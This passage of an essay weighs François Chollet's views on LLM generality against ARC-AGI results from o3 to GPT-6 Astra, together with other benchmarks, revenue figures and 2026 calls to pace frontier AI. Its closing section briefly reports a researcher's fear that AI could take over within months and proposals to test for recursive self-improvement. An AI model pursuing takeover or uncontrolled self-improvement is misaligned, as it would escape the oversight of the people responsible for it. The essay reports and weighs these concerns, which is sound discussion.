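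Patel had a good counterexample. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a dictionary and grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Patel said he couldn't learn to structure Spanish sentences from a dictionary. Chollet replied that he "would assume" that Gemini had found a suitable template in its vast training data. He had no direct evidence for this, and one could say the same about almost any success. The cipher is a better argument because anybody can test it.

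Later in the interview, Chollet conceded that LLMs clearly had "some degree" of generalisation, because they have to compress what they learn into reusable pieces. He also accepted Patel's suggestion that they covered the earliest part of a spectrum leading to general intelligence. So even by his standards, GPT-4's range of abilities was evidence of some generality, though in his view very little.

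### Would scale supply the rest?

The Patel interview has the fullest exchange on whether bigger models would get much further along that spectrum. Patel was playing devil's advocate, but he had a substantial case:

- Models often improve slowly on a benchmark and then suddenly master it. They may find the right answer once in a thousand tries, then once in a hundred, then once in ten, and soon almost always. They were already getting 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.
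- By his estimate, the models had fewer than a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), against 10–30 trillion synapses in a human brain, so there was plenty of room to grow.
- A team led by Jack Cole had reached 35% on ARC with a model about a thousandth the size of the largest ones.
- Future models would learn from images as well as text from the start, which might help with grids.

Chollet relied on his distinction between skill and intelligence. He argued that a model could pass tests like GSM8K by memorising a finite set of reasoning patterns, and that scaling up would only add more patterns. He also rejected the idea that the grids were the obstacle. They are small and easy to write out as text, and LLMs trained on particular puzzles could solve slight variations of those puzzles.

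Chollet was much more positive about Cole's result, but for a different reason from Patel's. Cole had trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, and then trained it a little more on each test puzzle as it arrived. Chollet said the score would have been only 1–2% without this second step. He thought the extra training worked because it let the model adapt, which ordinary LLMs could not do.

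Chollet preferred to combine neural networks with program search. Program search can find a general rule from one or two examples, but there are far too many possible programs to try. Neural networks need huge amounts of data but are good at guessing, so he wanted to use them to suggest which programs were worth trying.

Patel said his most optimistic friends agreed with Chollet that scaling wasn't enough. They wanted to add deliberate reasoning by rewarding models for chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and they expected this to be relatively straightforward. Chollet thought it was "the very hard and unobvious part", but he agreed that only experiments would settle the question. This disagreement matters more for the letter than the one about GPT-4 itself, because FLI wanted to pause work on GPT-4's successors.

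To change his mind, Chollet wanted to see a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to tasks that were truly new to it. He doubted that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year, but said that if one did, without training on data designed to anticipate the test, we would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI. This is a real commitment, though people could dispute whether a model met the training condition when companies keep their data secret.

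Patel set no comparable threshold. He found the LLMs' failures intriguing and thought some of his friends' explanations for them were contrived. At a dinner a few days earlier, these friends had assured him that an LLM could solve a sample puzzle, but ChatGPT then got it wrong. He imagined two ways ARC might be solved. Researchers might invent a new algorithm with explicit program search, which would take AI in a new direction. Or they might find a trick that worked with existing models, which would suggest that the models had the ability all along and that better ones wouldn't need the trick.

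The night before, two other friends had given the model Claude 3 Opus worked examples with explanations and had it write programs to produce the answers. They reported 25% on ARC's public puzzles. Chollet did not object to a model writing code, but he warned that the public puzzles were on GitHub, so models might have seen them in training. To encourage new ideas, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of over $1 million during the interview, with half of it for the first team to reach 85%.

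Chollet also claimed that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said the company had led other labs to stop publishing their best research, and that its success had drawn money and people into LLMs and away from other ideas. He recalled that the field had moved faster in 2015 or 2016, with perhaps a thousandth as many researchers, because they explored more directions.

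Chollet didn't explain how he had arrived at five to ten years. The claim also fits awkwardly with his view that whatever solved ARC would probably need parts of LLMs, since the work he called a detour was producing some of the components. But if he was right, halting the largest LLM projects in 2023 might have brought AGI closer by freeing researchers to try other approaches.

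## What have later AI systems shown?

In June 2024, Chollet doubted that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% six months later. ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet and Knoop's contest, has since brought out two harder versions of the test, and AI systems have gone from very low scores to high ones on both. These are some of the results, all for version 3 under the foundation's standard test conditions:

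| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (base LLM) | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, low-compute mode | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 31.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% |
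| ARC-AGI-3 | Best models at launch | March 2026 | below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 81.2% |

### What o3 added

Base LLMs, which answer directly without extended reasoning, had barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 in four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), in which Chollet assessed o3.

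ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 private puzzles. In low-compute mode, o3 generated six samples per puzzle and scored 75.7%, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. In high-compute mode, it generated 1,024 samples per puzzle, which raised the score to 87.5% and the cost to about $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. OpenAI later released a different version of o3. The preview's unusually heavy use of computation may explain why GPT-5 scored lower the following year.

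Chollet thinks of a base LLM as a store of millions of small programs. A prompt calls up one of them, and the model applies it. Suppose a puzzle's hidden rule is to mirror the grid and then recolour its largest object. A base LLM may have a program for each operation but none that combines them. Chollet thought o3 could assemble one by writing out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language that serves as a new program for that puzzle.

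He suggested that o3 searches through many such chains, with another model rating how promising each one is, somewhat as AlphaZero searches for good moves in a board game. He was guessing, because OpenAI hadn't published the details. Whatever the exact method, o3 was using extra computation to adapt to a new problem.

Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough" but didn't think o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. Even in high-compute mode, it left about 9% of ARC's public evaluation set unsolved. He expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 and a smart person to score over 95% without training.

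He saw two further limits. The chains were not programs that o3 could run and check, so the model judging them might be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also believed that o3 depended on reasoning examples that people had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero had taught itself. The second point is doubtful because OpenAI had said in September 2024 that it trained o1, o3's predecessor, to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

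### Was o3 good or bad news for Chollet's view?

Chollet took o3 as confirmation that bigger LLMs alone would not have matched its scores. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", he wrote. The jump from 5% to 75.7% is good evidence for this, and he had told Patel much the same six months before the results came out.

Chollet was right about what GPT-4 lacked, but he was much less accurate about how long it would take to add and seems to have badly overestimated the difficulty. OpenAI presented o3 only 21 months after releasing GPT-4. Chollet had told Patel that adding deliberate reasoning to LLMs would be very hard, but OpenAI announced o1 three months after that conversation.

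The result also weakens his complaint that OpenAI had led the field on a detour into LLMs and set back AGI by five to ten years. OpenAI built o3, the first system that he thought could really adapt to new tasks, and by his own account, a base LLM guided its search.

It is less clear whether o3 met Chollet's condition that the model must not train on data designed to anticipate the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. Chollet had published those puzzles for developers to use, but OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. Chollet could also say that o3 was more than an LLM. But after hearing him doubt that an LLM would reach 80%, few people would have expected OpenAI to reach that score by Christmas.

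### The second test

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format but used harder puzzles. Progress was again fast. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that refined the answers of Gemini 3 Pro, built by the company Poetiq, scored 54% at $30 per puzzle.

Chollet was unimpressed by how the labs had done it. In a Fast Company article, quoted by funkervogt in the forum discussion *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he said he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models specifically for the test. He said the company used the public puzzles to generate more training data, which he called "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. This repeats his earlier argument that skill can come from large amounts of training data, though outsiders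 can't easily check how much of the gain came from this method.

There is separate evidence that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-2 without being very general. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That model is far too small to be a serious candidate for AGI, yet it scored nearly as high as Opus 4.5 had a year earlier.

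The contest's entrants have now largely beaten the test too. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams passed 85%. Chen's system had to run offline, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that it won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

### The third test

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. Chollet (2026) explains that players get no instructions and have to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan their moves. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*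 then announced a record of 1.5%.

These models already did well on the older tests. Opus 4.8 scored 92.5% on version 1 and about 72% on version 2, so its failure on version 3 supports Chollet's warning that high scores on one kind of novelty may not carry over to another. But scores on version 3 soon rose, to 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and then to 62.7% with its GPT-6 Astra in September.

Astra also scored 99.9%, and the difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

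The two harnesses gave very different results even when Astra did little reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game on which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard harness.

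TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. The adapter's score does seem reasonable for comparing Astra with people, though. People remember why they made their last move, and a test that removes most of a model's memory of its reasons partly measures how well the model writes notes.

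ARC Prize also counted how many actions a player needed to complete a level. It had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median for those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

This result makes it especially hard to use Chollet's theory against Astra. The number of actions roughly measures how much experience a player needs in a new game, and Astra needed less than most people did. His formula also accounts for what a system knows beforehand, which nobody can measure for Astra, so the result doesn't prove that Astra is more intelligent than people in his sense. But the result is much closer to what he wanted to measure in 2019 than an exam score is.

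The way Astra played also looks rather like the approach Chollet had recommended. It invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. Marcus had long argued for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "extraordinarily" vindicating. He added that the key question was how robust the ability was, and that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

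OpenAI announced an "AGI era" with Astra. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that solving the test would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

This is a fair reason for caution, but the standard may be shifting. In his 2024 assessment of o3, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived when people could no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Most people don't find that easy. If ordinary people struggle with the new test, failing it won't show that an AI lacks general intelligence by Chollet's 2024 criterion.

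### Beyond puzzles and games

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence against the idea that AI only repeats what it has seen. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, so there was no existing proof for the model to memorise.

The ARC Prize team attributes such results to AI working exhaustively through problems that people have already stated formally, and regards inventing new ideas as something AI still lacks. This may be partly right. But if proving the Riemann hypothesis still counts as filling in gaps between known examples, then so does most of what human mathematicians do, and the description is no longer much use for identifying what AI can't do.

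METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. These tasks are largely software work with checkable answers, which makes them relatively easy to train on. METR's results are therefore strong evidence of skill at long, useful work but weaker evidence that AI can learn any new job.

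The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an AI agent's work on real, paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a large increase in about a year, though the model still fell short on most projects.

AI models also still find ordinary office work difficult. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two top models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. High benchmark scores can still overstate how well a model would do in a particular job.

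Some failures are much more basic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

Chollet would expect this sort of weakness, since a system that has properly understood an easy question should also be able to answer a close variant. But 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, so many may reflect trouble reading the images rather than poor reasoning, as with GPT-4V in 2023. The researchers had also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. The exam shows that tasks which are easy for people and hard for AI still exist, but they have become harder to find.

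### The January 2023 forecast

Chollet's forecast that the AI business would probably have only limited success in a few niches has held up poorly. More than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. Marketing copy and similar niches could hardly account for that revenue.

Chollet's comparison with web3 was partly about investors paying for stories, and that worry remains. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's revenue had been roughly flat for two months. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors could still lose a great deal of money, but the demand is real and much greater than Chollet expected.

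### Chollet's timelines and the new calls to slow down

After leaving Google, Chollet founded the research lab Ndea with Knoop in January 2025 to pursue his idea of combining neural networks with program search. That year he also cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

In February 2026, Chollet wrote that he expected AI to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted it directly. Astra's results came about six months after the benchmark's launch. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he then described progress as twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward again. He had called AGI "a pipe dream" in January 2023 but now expected it fairly soon, although he still thought AI hadn't reached it.

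Other people have become more worried as well as more impressed. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

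Amodei opposes a general pause. But according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Patel, who played devil's advocate for scaling in 2024, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

These calls focus much more on AI speeding up its own development than the 2023 letter did. Chollet could reply, as he argued in his 2017 essay, that bottlenecks would keep self-improving systems to a steady pace. But in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize said it now wants to work out how to test AI for recursive self-improvement. He does not appear to have commented publicly on *Pacing the Frontier* or Amodei's proposals.
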